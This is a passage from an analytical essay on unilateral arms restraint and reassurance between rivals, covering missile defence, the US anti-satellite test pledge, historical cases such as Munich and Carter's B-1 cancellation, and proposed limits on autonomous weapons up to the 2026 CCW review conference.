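Russian officials accepted that American officials were sincerely trying to reassure them by sharing information, but they still wanted "clear-cut guarantees" that the system would never develop into a threat to Russia's nuclear deterrent. This is very close to the commitment problem, because they could believe Obama and still worry about what a later president would do with better interceptors.

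Some American experts concluded from the Russian response that Moscow objected because of domestic politics, or because it desperately wanted to keep some leverage over stronger countries. Gallagher thinks many Russian officials were genuinely worried, though less about what the interceptors could do than about American willingness to ignore Russian objections, which President George W. Bush had shown by leaving the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Soviet leaders had disliked SDI for a similar reason.

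The demand for a legal guarantee fits both interpretations. Bush had withdrawn from the 1972 treaty lawfully, so Russians knew that a new treaty would not bind the United States for ever. It would still have given them some warning and made a change of policy more awkward, so the demand was sensible. But Russian officials also knew that the US Senate was very unlikely to approve limits on missile defence. When it approved New START in 2010, it attached provisions meant to avoid such limits. Moscow could therefore keep its grievance by demanding a guarantee that Obama could not deliver.

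Historians have nothing like the Stalin–Molotov cables for these years, so they cannot say how Russian leaders discussed the American changes among themselves. The public record offers stronger evidence that these leaders genuinely worried about future American power than that they feared the system the United States was building. That system's few dozen interceptors could not have stopped Russia's arsenal of well over a thousand warheads.

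### The anti-satellite test pledge

In April 2022 the Biden administration pledged that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from Earth and hit a satellite. Such tests leave debris that can damage other spacecraft. Russia had carried one out five months earlier, and China, the United States and India had all destroyed their own satellites since 2007.

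The pledge had no conditions, so at first it limited only the United States. American diplomats then asked other countries to join. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it. More than 30 countries, most of them American allies, have now made the commitment. By seeking a general limit, the United States revived the suspicion that it was trying to keep its lead, which a purely unilateral pledge would have avoided.

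Russia and China objected that the pledge left the United States free to develop, deploy and use anti-satellite weapons, and that it had stopped testing only when it no longer needed to. The objection has some force. The United States destroyed a satellite with a missile-defence interceptor in 2008, and it can still test such interceptors against missiles without breaking its pledge. It also relies heavily on satellites, so it has a strong interest in keeping orbits free of debris.

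But a ban on these tests would not have frozen Russia or China at an early stage, because both had already shown that they could hit a satellite. They preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which would not have stopped them from developing ground-based anti-satellite missiles. Each side wanted to limit the activities it needed least, so the Russian and Chinese objections look at least partly convenient. No private records are available to show how seriously officials in either country took them.

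In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao suggests that the proposal's source mattered as well as its content. He thinks a sensible measure now risks stronger opposition from Moscow and Beijing if Washington proposes it than if a third country does, and he cites their response to the test pledge as an example.

### The effect on other countries

An offer that fails to reassure a rival may still be worth making if it influences other countries. Elsewhere in the annex, Sarah Erickson notes that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed the commitment not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests, although the major space powers have not matched it. She thinks this wider support helps establish a norm. If she is right, a country considering such a test can expect more criticism and may decide against it, whatever it thinks of the United States.

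The Baruch Plan also had an effect on other countries. The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted it by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote could not put the plan into effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. But Molotov had added inspection to the Soviet proposals because leaving it out was hurting Moscow at the United Nations. Arguing in front of other countries therefore changed the Soviet Union's stated position, though not necessarily what it was willing to do.

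A government needs publicity to win other countries over to a norm, but publicity can make its rival harder to reassure because the offer then looks like an attempt to embarrass the rival. Zhao recommends that Washington give up the credit and encourage countries outside the two blocs, particularly in the Global South, to lead campaigns for such measures. In 2025, however, Italy, a NATO member, proposed considering a legally binding version of the test pledge.

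## Does restraint signal weakness?

Russia and China treated the American anti-satellite pledge as a calculated move by a country protecting its lead. Critics of restraint usually worry instead that a rival will attribute a concession to a lack of resolve or means. The rival would then expect further concessions, so it would demand more or build more. This is the deterrence model's case against unilateral reassurance, and it fails if any one of these steps fails.

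### Where the argument can break down

A rival that thinks a concession is fake will not take it as weakness. Many Soviet officers believed that the United States had kept its biological weapons after Nixon renounced them in 1969. They may have thought him dishonest, but they had no reason to see the renunciation as a sign of weakness.

Rivals that do believe a concession often attribute it to something other than weakness. Reagan and his advisers saw Gorbachev's test moratorium as a clever move by a country that had just finished its tests. Bush's 1991 cuts would have been hard to see as timid, because he had won a war against Iraq a few months earlier and was giving up weapons that his navy was already interested in removing.

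A rival will expect further concessions only if it also thinks that whatever caused this one will happen again. Scrapping a useless weapon reveals little about whether a government would scrap a useful one. But if a government made cuts because it ran out of money, it will probably have to cut again, and a rival that knows this can sensibly wait for more.

Even then, the rival will demand or build more only if it wants more and can act. A state with no further claims has nothing to demand, and one whose factories are already at full capacity cannot build faster.

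### Less afraid and less impressed

A single concession can make a rival both less afraid of the state offering it and less convinced of that state's resolve. After Gorbachev promised in December 1988 to withdraw tanks from Europe and let his allies choose their own governments, many Western officials became less afraid of a Soviet attack. As he let one communist government after another fall, they also came to doubt that Moscow would fight to keep its allies. In 1990 the United States and West Germany pressed for a united Germany inside NATO, and Gorbachev accepted it. Although they were not aggressive, they asked for more because he had reassured them and because they thought he would give way.

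A lower estimate of resolve does not always change what a rival does, however. Suppose a rival wants an island the offering state holds. The rival gains 10 from a challenge if the state gives way and loses 10 if the state fights. If *r* is the probability that the state will fight, the expected value of a challenge is 10(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 10 − 20*r*, which is positive only when *r* is below one half.

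Before the concession, the rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the state is planning to attack it and an 80 per cent chance that the state would fight for the island. Afterwards it puts these chances at 10 and 60 per cent. It is less afraid and less convinced of the state's resolve, but it would still expect a challenge to leave it worse off. If it had put the chance that the state would fight at 40 per cent, it would have expected to gain 2 from a challenge and might have tried one.

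### When the risk is worth taking

A government considering a concession has to weigh the chance of calming a frightened rival against the chance of encouraging an aggressive one. Suppose a concession would cut the risk of war by 4 percentage points if the rival is arming out of fear, and raise it by 6 points if the rival is aggressive. If *q* is the probability that the rival is fearful, the expected change in risk is 6(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 6 − 10*q*, percentage points. The concession lowers the expected risk only if *q* is above 0.6, so if the two types of rival are equally likely, it raises the risk by 1 point.

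Two officials can therefore agree on a concession's effects and still disagree on whether to make it, because one thinks the rival is probably frightened and the other is less sure. Nobody can measure these numbers for a real rival, and they omit other effects, such as the money saved and the lower risk of accidents.

The calculation also assumes that a rival is either fearful or aggressive, but Glaser's greedy and insecure state is both. If the concession both calmed and emboldened such a rival, the risk of war would rise by 2 points, and the state making it would do better to seek a step that calmed the rival without giving it an opening.

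### Do states get a reputation for giving way?

President Truman justified fighting in Korea by saying that failure to respond "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere." Thomas Schelling and other early writers on deterrence likewise thought a state that gave way in Asia would face bolder rivals in Europe too.

Later research found little evidence in the records that leaders read an adversary's restraint as weakness. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders did not use American behaviour in minor regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Press (2004) found in *The Credibility of Power* that German leaders in the 1930s believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. Whether the Allies had kept earlier commitments did not seem to affect these judgements.

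Jonathan Mercer argued on psychological grounds that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances of the crisis and its firmness to its character. If so, adversaries can earn a reputation for toughness but not for weakness. The habit of attributing friendly acts to pressure makes reassurance difficult, but it would then also give the state offering reassurance some protection, because a rival that thinks circumstances forced a concession has less reason to expect another when those circumstances change.

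Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that these critics looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong place. They say past behaviour shapes what leaders believe about a rival's interests, so treating reputation and interests as competing explanations is misleading. Once a crisis starts, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements, and seldom mention old disputes they have already taken into account. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands in 1982 because it had made deals over its colonial interests since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. Argentine leaders discussed this record before they invaded, so a historian who read only the papers from the crisis would miss that discussion.

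Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether backing down invites new challenges, using 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and assumed that the effect faded over ten years. A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in the past decade, even after they controlled for relative power and for how often the country got into disputes. When they excluded challenges by the state it had yielded to, the increase was about 60 per cent. A change of leader made no clear difference.

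These are multiples of a small risk, because most pairs of states have no dispute in most years. Countries that yield may also be weak in ways the data do not capture, although the result held when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs of countries.

The findings apply to arms restraint only indirectly. A country counted as having yielded only if it gave way in a dispute involving threats or force, so Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons would not qualify. The effect of yielding also carried over poorly from one issue to another. Yielding in a territorial dispute made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that could have been due to chance. On this evidence, a voluntary cut in weapons should do less to invite a territorial challenge than giving up land under threat.

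The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite related evidence that governments that make concessions to one separatist group are more likely to face others. A sceptic replied in the same publication that America's record probably influences its adversaries, but that the United States does not have to intervene in one country to coerce another.

### Britain slows its dreadnoughts

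HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in February 1906, had more than twice the gun-power of any earlier battleship and made every navy's older ships look out of date, including Britain's. In July the new Liberal government announced that it would start three more ships of this type that year instead of four. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7* (1906), the official record of the Commons debate, it also cut new ocean-going destroyers from five to two and submarines from 12 to eight. Together, these cuts reduced the programme's cost from £9.3 million to £6.8 million. For the following year the government planned two large armoured ships instead of four, and would add a third if its arms-reduction proposals failed at the coming peace conference at The Hague.

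The conference agreed on no such limits, and Britain built the third ship. In 1908 the German parliament amended the country's naval law to require the replacement of battleships and cruisers after 20 years (the text is printed in Steinberg, 1971, *The Novelle of 1908*). The earlier law had kept battleships in service for 25. Germany now had to start four large ships a year until 1911, so it sped up its shipbuilding after Britain had slowed down.

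To blame the German law on British restraint, we would have to show that Germany would have built less if Britain had built more. The timing makes this doubtful. Steinberg cites papers on the fleet's development from the files of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme. The papers date from November 1905 and June and July 1906, before the British announcement. They do not show when Tirpitz settled on the terms of the 1908 law, but he was clearly thinking about a larger fleet before Britain cut anything.

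Tirpitz's memoirs do not describe a weakening Britain either. In *England and the German Fleet*, Tirpitz (1920) complains that the English had "forced upon us" the cost of dreadnoughts. He says he held back in 1904 and 1905 because larger demands would probably have brought a direct threat of war and the navy could not have absorbed more ships. He was writing after Germany's defeat and had a strong motive to blame Britain for the race. Still, if he had seen the 1906 cut as a loss of nerve, we might expect him to boast of having exploited it.

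German observers may not have thought the cut was unusual. Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, from a later debate, records that British governments had substantially reduced their declared programmes every year from 1903–04 to 1906–07. Arthur Lee, an opposition member who attacked the 1906 decision, said that influential voices abroad suspected Britain, a world empire, of cunningly trying to restrict the growth of its rivals. Lee wanted to discredit the policy and may have exaggerated, but his report goes against his own party's fear that Britain would look weak.

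The cut did little to reassure Germany either. Some Germans feared that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet without warning, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet. Britain could launch such an attack just as easily with one dreadnought fewer. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, Britain wanted an agreement mainly to make its superiority cheaper, and neither country would bargain over the essentials of its programme.

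Lee was right to warn of one danger, "a panic in a few years, followed by an avalanche of extravagant expenditure". In 1909, the new German law and intelligence about German shipyards set off a naval scare in Britain, which eventually ordered eight dreadnoughts. A steadier programme might have made the scare milder. This harm from restraint came from British opinion and did not depend on anyone in Berlin thinking Britain weak.

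Britain's earlier firmness had not worked well. In 1889 it announced that its navy would match the next two largest combined, partly to discourage France and Russia from competing. Both countries responded by spending more on their fleets, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine.

### What Hitler learned at Munich

Munich, the case that critics of concessions cite most, was a concession of territory rather than an act of arms restraint. In September 1938 Britain and France, which were both rearming, agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. The agreement also gave Germany the main Czechoslovak fortifications and ruined an ally of France. A state that scraps its own weapons does not hand its rival land or factories.

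Hitler did think less of the Western leaders after Munich. On 22 August 1939, ten days before he invaded Poland, he spoke to his military commanders. No official minutes were issued, but unofficial notes survive through Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence. In them Hitler calls his enemies "little worms" and says that he saw them at Munich. He also gives military reasons for confidence, saying that British rearmament had not gone far, that a blockade would fail, and that the French could not attack successfully from behind their border defences.

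Press's evidence favours the military reasons. But Munich could have encouraged Hitler both by shifting the military balance and by making Britain and France look weak, and the notes mention both. He also had a reason to belittle the enemy, because he was trying to steady his generals before a dangerous war. Munich probably made Hitler surer that Britain and France would not fight for Poland, although the balance of forces might have persuaded him anyway.

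Hitler already wanted war before the Munich conference and had ordered preparations for an attack on Czechoslovakia, so refusing his demands might have brought war in 1938. Peden, in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, describes Churchill's later claim that a coalition could "easily" have stopped Hitler that year. Record thinks such claims do not survive scrutiny. He agrees that appeasement was a terrible policy towards Hitler, but thinks this is clear only in hindsight.

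British leaders greatly overestimated the chance that Hitler was acting out of fear. That chance was close to zero, so by the calculation above, almost any concession would have been a mistake.

### Carter, the B-1 and the neutron bomb

On 30 June 1977 President Carter cancelled production of the B-1, a new long-range bomber, and chose to arm older B-52s with cruise missiles. The following April he deferred production of the neutron bomb, a battlefield warhead designed to kill tank crews mainly by radiation. He said the final decision would depend partly on whether the Soviet Union showed restraint. Meanwhile the Soviet Union kept deploying the SS-20, a mobile three-warhead missile that could reach all of Western Europe.

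Carter cannot have caused the SS-20 programme, because the Soviet Union began flight tests in 1974 and deployment in 1976, and he took office in January 1977. His decisions might have encouraged Moscow to build more of the missiles than it otherwise would have, but this is doubtful because deployment continued under firmer policies. The Soviet Union had well over 100 SS-20s by December 1979, when NATO decided to base new American missiles in Europe. In 1981 Reagan revived the B-1 and ordered production of neutron warheads. By late 1983 the Soviet Union had about 350 SS-20s.

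The recollections of the General Staff officers Danilevich and Batenin also suggest that the Soviet build-up had internal causes. Neither man was explaining the SS-20 in particular, but officials who bought weapons in the way the two men described would not have needed encouragement from Carter.

Soviet leaders may still have thought less of Carter's resolve. Moscow had campaigned loudly against the neutron bomb, and Carter's deferral angered the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who had taken political risks to support the weapon. Soviet officials could reasonably have concluded that public pressure divided NATO, and they ran a similar campaign against the Pershing II. Brezhnev did reciprocate in a small way that required little of him, saying that the Soviet Union would not produce neutron weapons unless the United States did.

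Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber was poor evidence of weakness, because he chose cruise missiles instead. Soviet air defences would now have to deal with large numbers of small, low-flying missiles.

### Does American inaction stop anyone?

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge (2026) argues that rivals arm to achieve their own political goals, not because the United States arms, and that they will not stop if it stops. In her account, Germany before 1914 used naval talks to get through the "danger zone" in which Britain might have attacked its unfinished fleet. In January 1977, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reported that American restraint "has not been reciprocated". After the Cold War, the United States stopped testing nuclear warheads and cut its nuclear arsenal in Europe by 97 per cent from its 1970s peak. North Korea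 nevertheless built a bomb, Russia kept a large stock of shorter-range weapons, and China is now expanding its arsenal quickly.

These cases are good evidence that American restraint does not reliably stop other countries from arming, but they do not show that restraint made those countries arm. If rivals pursue their plans with "minimal regard" for what the United States does, as Dodge says, they would have built many of these weapons anyway. But the argument that restraint signals weakness depends on rivals watching American restraint closely and responding to it.

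Dodge describes one way restraint could have increased Soviet arms. According to the Soviet general Nikolai Detinov, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences was a "pleasant surprise" to Moscow because it freed money for offensive missiles. That is a real drawback, but it came from a negotiated treaty that bound both sides, and Soviet leaders could have welcomed the savings without thinking the Americans weak.

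Dodge's account of the 1970s as a time of American restraint is also incomplete. The United States was putting multiple warheads on many of its missiles, which Glaser notes the Soviets saw as an increased threat. Dodge plausibly attributes the slowdown in Russian arming in the 1990s to economic collapse rather than American cuts. But if a poor economy can explain why a rival stopped arming after American restraint, economic growth can partly explain why it started again.

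Glaser's 1992 article answers the general claim differently, arguing that the political effect of a military policy depends on why the adversary wants to expand and on whether the policy is offensive or defensive. A state may seek expansion because it feels insecure. To discredit the spiral model for the First World War, Glaser says, a historian would have to show that Germany's interest in war did not come from insecurity, and evidence of German ambition is not enough. Dodge quotes Tirpitz's aim in 1900 of a fleet so strong that even an enemy that defeated it would lose its position in the world. Either an ambitious state or one hoping to deter a stronger navy could want such a fleet.

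Glaser also points out that a concession can work by strengthening one faction in the rival's government against another. In 1908 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, was beginning to question the naval race, while the Kaiser refused any concession. British restraint might have helped Bülow argue for a slower programme, or helped his opponents claim that pressure on Britain was working. Treating Germany as a single actor with fixed goals hides both possibilities.

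### Keeping strength in reserve

A state can reduce the danger of emboldening an aggressive rival by keeping enough strength to discourage exploitation. Suppose this reduces the harm from an aggressive rival in the earlier calculation from 6 points to 2, but also reassures a fearful rival less, so the benefit falls from 4 points to 3. The expected change in the risk of war is now 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q*, or 2 − 5*q*, so the concession lowers the expected risk if the chance that the rival is fearful is above 0.4, rather than 0.6 as before.

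Osgood's rule of keeping enough nuclear weapons to retaliate lets a state show restraint without giving up its deterrent. A state can also give up weapons suited to attack while keeping those suited to defence. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the key features of a cooperative policy, even when a state adopts it alone. Such a strategy is difficult for a state that has promised to defend distant allies, because the forces needed to defend them can often be used to attack too.

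Another method is to announce what would end the restraint. Britain did this with its third ship in 1907. Winston Churchill, who took charge of the navy in 1911, went further by tying the number of new British battleships to German construction (International Churchill Society, 2015). Germany could then see that building more ships would gain it nothing and building fewer would save both countries money. Churchill also proposed a pause in building, but 1914-1918-online describes the later talk of "naval holidays" as propaganda, and by then neither government trusted the other enough to stop.

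NATO combined restraint and strength in December 1979. It decided to base 572 new American missiles in Europe and announced at the same time that it would withdraw 1,000 older nuclear warheads from the continent. Few people could have taken the withdrawal for weakness, but it probably did little to reassure Moscow, which was far more worried about the new missiles.

A leader can also show resolve on an unrelated matter. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* cites a report that Soviet officials were impressed when Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981, and it treats such domestic decisions as a neglected source of a leader's reputation abroad. If that is right, a leader who has recently been firm at home may be able to give up a weapon with less risk of seeming weak.

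Restraint can avoid signaling weakness only if the rival knows about the strength behind it. When Carter cancelled the B-1, his administration was already paying for secret research on aircraft that radar could barely detect. It didn't publicly confirm this until August 1980, three years after the cancellation and too late to affect how anyone interpreted it.

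## Offers of restraint on autonomous weapons

After Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, the Soviet Union could use satellites to see whether a fleet of them ever appeared. If a government promised not to let its drones choose their own targets, a rival could observe much less, because the promise would concern software and orders.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the treaty's expert group, similarly describes weapons and other technology that work together to find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. Some autonomous weapons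 are decades old, such as the guns on many warships that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically because no sailor could react in time.

### What a state could give up

A state could renounce a class of weapons, such as those that behave in ways their users cannot predict. It could also rule out a type of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that attack people. Such a ban would still allow those that attack tanks or radars. A state could also limit how its forces use the weapons by confining them to a small area for a few hours or by requiring a person to approve each strike. A nuclear-armed state could promise that only humans will ever decide to launch its nuclear weapons.

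Most of these proposals come from people worried about civilians and the laws of war, and a limit that protects civilians may do little to reassure a rival government. Suppose Chinese generals worry that American drones could find and destroy their mobile missile launchers at the start of a war. An American promise not to attack people with autonomous weapons would leave the launchers as exposed as before. A promise to keep such drones away from nuclear forces would address their worry more directly.

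Giving up the automatic guns on warships would reassure nobody, since these guns threaten only incoming missiles and aircraft. Glaser distinguishes offensive from defensive forces in this way, but the distinction is harder to apply to a small drone, which can guard a trench or attack one.

### Why autonomy is hard to check

A person can steer a drone by radio all the way to its target, hand over to software for the last few hundred metres, or let the drone find and attack a target on its own. The aircraft looks the same to an outside observer in each case. As the Turkish broadcaster A News notes, public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

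A drone that keeps chasing a moving truck after jamming has cut its radio link is probably steering itself. But that behavior shows only what one drone did in one attack. Its owner can load different software the next day, so even a rival that had examined every drone in a warehouse could not be sure how they would behave afterward.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how hard a technology is to limit depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is integrated into armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look exposes many of the state's other secrets. Agreements are least likely when both problems are present. Both apply to software that recognises objects, since a delivery drone and an attack drone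 may use much the same code, and armies want such software for many purposes besides attack.

Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of what a state risks by letting inspectors in. One state chooses whether to try to arm and whether to allow monitoring. Its rival chooses whether to fight or how much to concede. Without a deal, the first state stays closed even though its rival knows it is arming, because monitoring would weaken it in a conflict and the rival could then offer it less or attack.

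The model also shows why speed matters. Without a deal, a state will try to arm if *k* < *δλ*(*W*ₙ − *W*c), where *k* is the cost of an attempt, *λ* is its chance of success, *δ* is the weight the state gives the next period, and *W*ₙ and *W*c are its expected payoffs from a conflict with and without the new weapon. If those payoffs are 60 and 40, *λ* is one half and *δ* is 0.9, any attempt that costs less than 9 is worth making. Adding a new mode to drones that an army already owns may cost very little and work at the first attempt.

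A deal without inspections can still hold if each attempt to cheat is unlikely to succeed, because a cheating state then has to keep trying and risk discovery each time. If a secret missile programme takes ten years and a rival has a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each year, the programme has about a 35 per cent chance of finishing undiscovered. A software change that takes a single step, with the same 10 per cent risk of discovery, would have a 90 per cent chance.

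Inspections could improve those odds, but they can also expose a weapon's weaknesses. Suppose a state would gain 4 by secretly breaking a pledge and lose 6 if its rival found out. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*, so the rival can rely on the pledge only when *p* is above 0.4. Watching from outside gives a *p* of 0.1. Inspecting the software raises it to 0.7, but the inspectors also learn how to fool the drones, a loss of 8 to the state. If mutual restraint is worth only 5 to the state, it will refuse the inspectors and the rival will ignore the pledge. Both states would accept a method that gave a *p* of 0.5 and reduced the inspected state's loss to 3.

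In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that a state record the human decision behind each strike and publish a digital fingerprint of the record. If anyone questioned a strike, the state could release that record alone, and others could check it against the fingerprint for later changes. Such records might help in a war, but a rival would learn much less from them in peacetime, when there are few strikes to record and the rival mainly wants to know what the state's drones could do.

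A state that makes a unilateral pledge can choose what to show, which limits the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, but its rival knows the display is selective. The Soviet health minister who toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial, and a visitor to a drone factory might well think the same.

### China's offer of 2018

In April 2018 China told the expert group in Geneva that it would support a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, then clarified that it did not mean to ban their development.

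China's offer covered only a narrow class of weapons. A Chinese position paper from that month described them as weapons that act without any human involvement, cannot be switched off once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn for themselves in ways their makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so even an aggressive China would have given up almost nothing by accepting the ban. China was also only offering to join a treaty, and it did not bind itself in the meantime.

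Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, pointed out that China's air force had announced a competition for autonomous drone swarms on the day China made its offer. In a speech in November 2019, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, complained that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes with full autonomy. Esper was arguing for more American work on military AI and had reason to stress the threat, so his speech is not very good evidence of how worried he was. Nothing in it suggests that the Chinese offer had reassured him.

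Even a broader ban on use would have left the weapons in existence, and states can keep such a ban without feeling safe from each other. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war but not its manufacture. Britain and Germany had both joined it by 1930, yet by the time war broke out in 1939 the British government had handed out about 38 million gas masks. Neither country used gas against the other in battle, probably more because they feared retaliation than because of the protocol.

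### American rules and the 2023 declaration

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises its central requirement as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets out how officials must review and test these weapons, but it does not ban them or require a person to approve each strike. Its purpose was to prevent accidents and unlawful attacks rather than to reassure China or Russia.

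A president can change the directive without other countries' agreement. Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and called for yearly reviews to keep up with the technology. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum is part of a wider effort to speed up American AI and keep the country ahead of China. An article in Small Wars Journal suggested the update might relax the thresholds for less dangerous systems. The deadline passed in early September, and the government had not published a new version by late that month.

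Other decisions that autumn pointed towards more autonomy. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to the Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two months later, an internal memorandum set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). By the end of 2026, a Chinese analyst who had taken some comfort from the directive in 2023 would have had good reason to reconsider.

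The United States also wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and launched it in February 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing governments pledge to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. Each government applies it through its own rules, and the American rules are largely those in the directive that Trump ordered rewritten.

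An aggressive government would also want most of the declaration's measures, since a drone that malfunctions may attack its own side. Endorsing the declaration is therefore weak evidence of peaceful aims. China and Russia's refusal to endorse it is not much better evidence of fear, since a government may decline to sign a text simply because its rival drafted it.

### Human control over nuclear launch

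In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises that year. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later, but Congress had by then put a similar principle into the annual defence law.

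The statement required little sacrifice, because no leader is eager to let a computer start a nuclear war. But automation has some value as a threat. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz describe survey experiments on British members of Parliament and the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found nuclear threats more credible when an automated system would carry them out, and were more willing to back down. A state that renounces such a system therefore gives up a means of intimidation, though a very dangerous one.

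Nobody can verify a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because states guard their launch procedures more closely than almost anything else. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could order its surviving missiles to launch after an attack had destroyed the leadership, provided a small crew in a bunker agreed. The Western public learned about it only in 1993. Had Moscow promised in 1985 to keep humans in control, outsiders would not have known that Perimeter existed, let alone whether it broke the promise.

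The wording also allows a good deal of automation. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but software could still determine what information the decision-maker sees. Stanislav Petrov rejected a false report of American missiles in 1983 partly because he distrusted a new warning system. An officer who has been right to trust the computer for ten years might not reject a similar report.

The pledge could reduce one fear, that of a machine launching missiles by mistake, and this would be useful even between governments that remain sure of each other's hostility. No published record shows whether Chinese or American leaders worried less after the Lima meeting, and the meeting did not change either country's missiles or its plans for using them.

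### The conference of November 2026

On 4 September 2026, the expert group in Geneva settled the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported later that month that American and Russian diplomats had weakened the text on the last day by removing requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably, for users to consider ethics, and for a person to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua relayed this account in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026).

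According to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the agreed elements retain some limits on autonomous weapons. Under these elements, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, restrict their targets, duration and area, and, where feasible, make it possible to stop them. Responsibility also cannot pass to a machine.

On 29 October, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. China and eight other countries abstained.

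The treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol, with 25 days of talks and a draft ready in 2027. The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could apply such a document at once and revise it as technology changed, that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

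Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on other people's accounts of closed meetings. The official document does not record who objected or why.

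Early on 21 November the conference instructed the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The group's previous task had been only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). It will meet for ten days in each of the next two years, beginning on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028 on whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

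Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Ukraine depends heavily on drones, but it risked little by taking this position, because the conference worked by consensus and everyone knew that Russia was likely to object. China's abstention in October also carried little risk, since it committed China to nothing. In a working paper before the conference, China (2025) had promised to support the preparations and called for stronger conventional arms control in general terms.

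### What a refusal says about fear

What governments were willing to sign at the conference is a poor guide to how much they feared one another. Russia may have refused because it fears American technology and thinks autonomous weapons will help it keep up. It may equally have refused because it expects those weapons to be useful in the war it is fighting, or because its diplomats had no authority to agree. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

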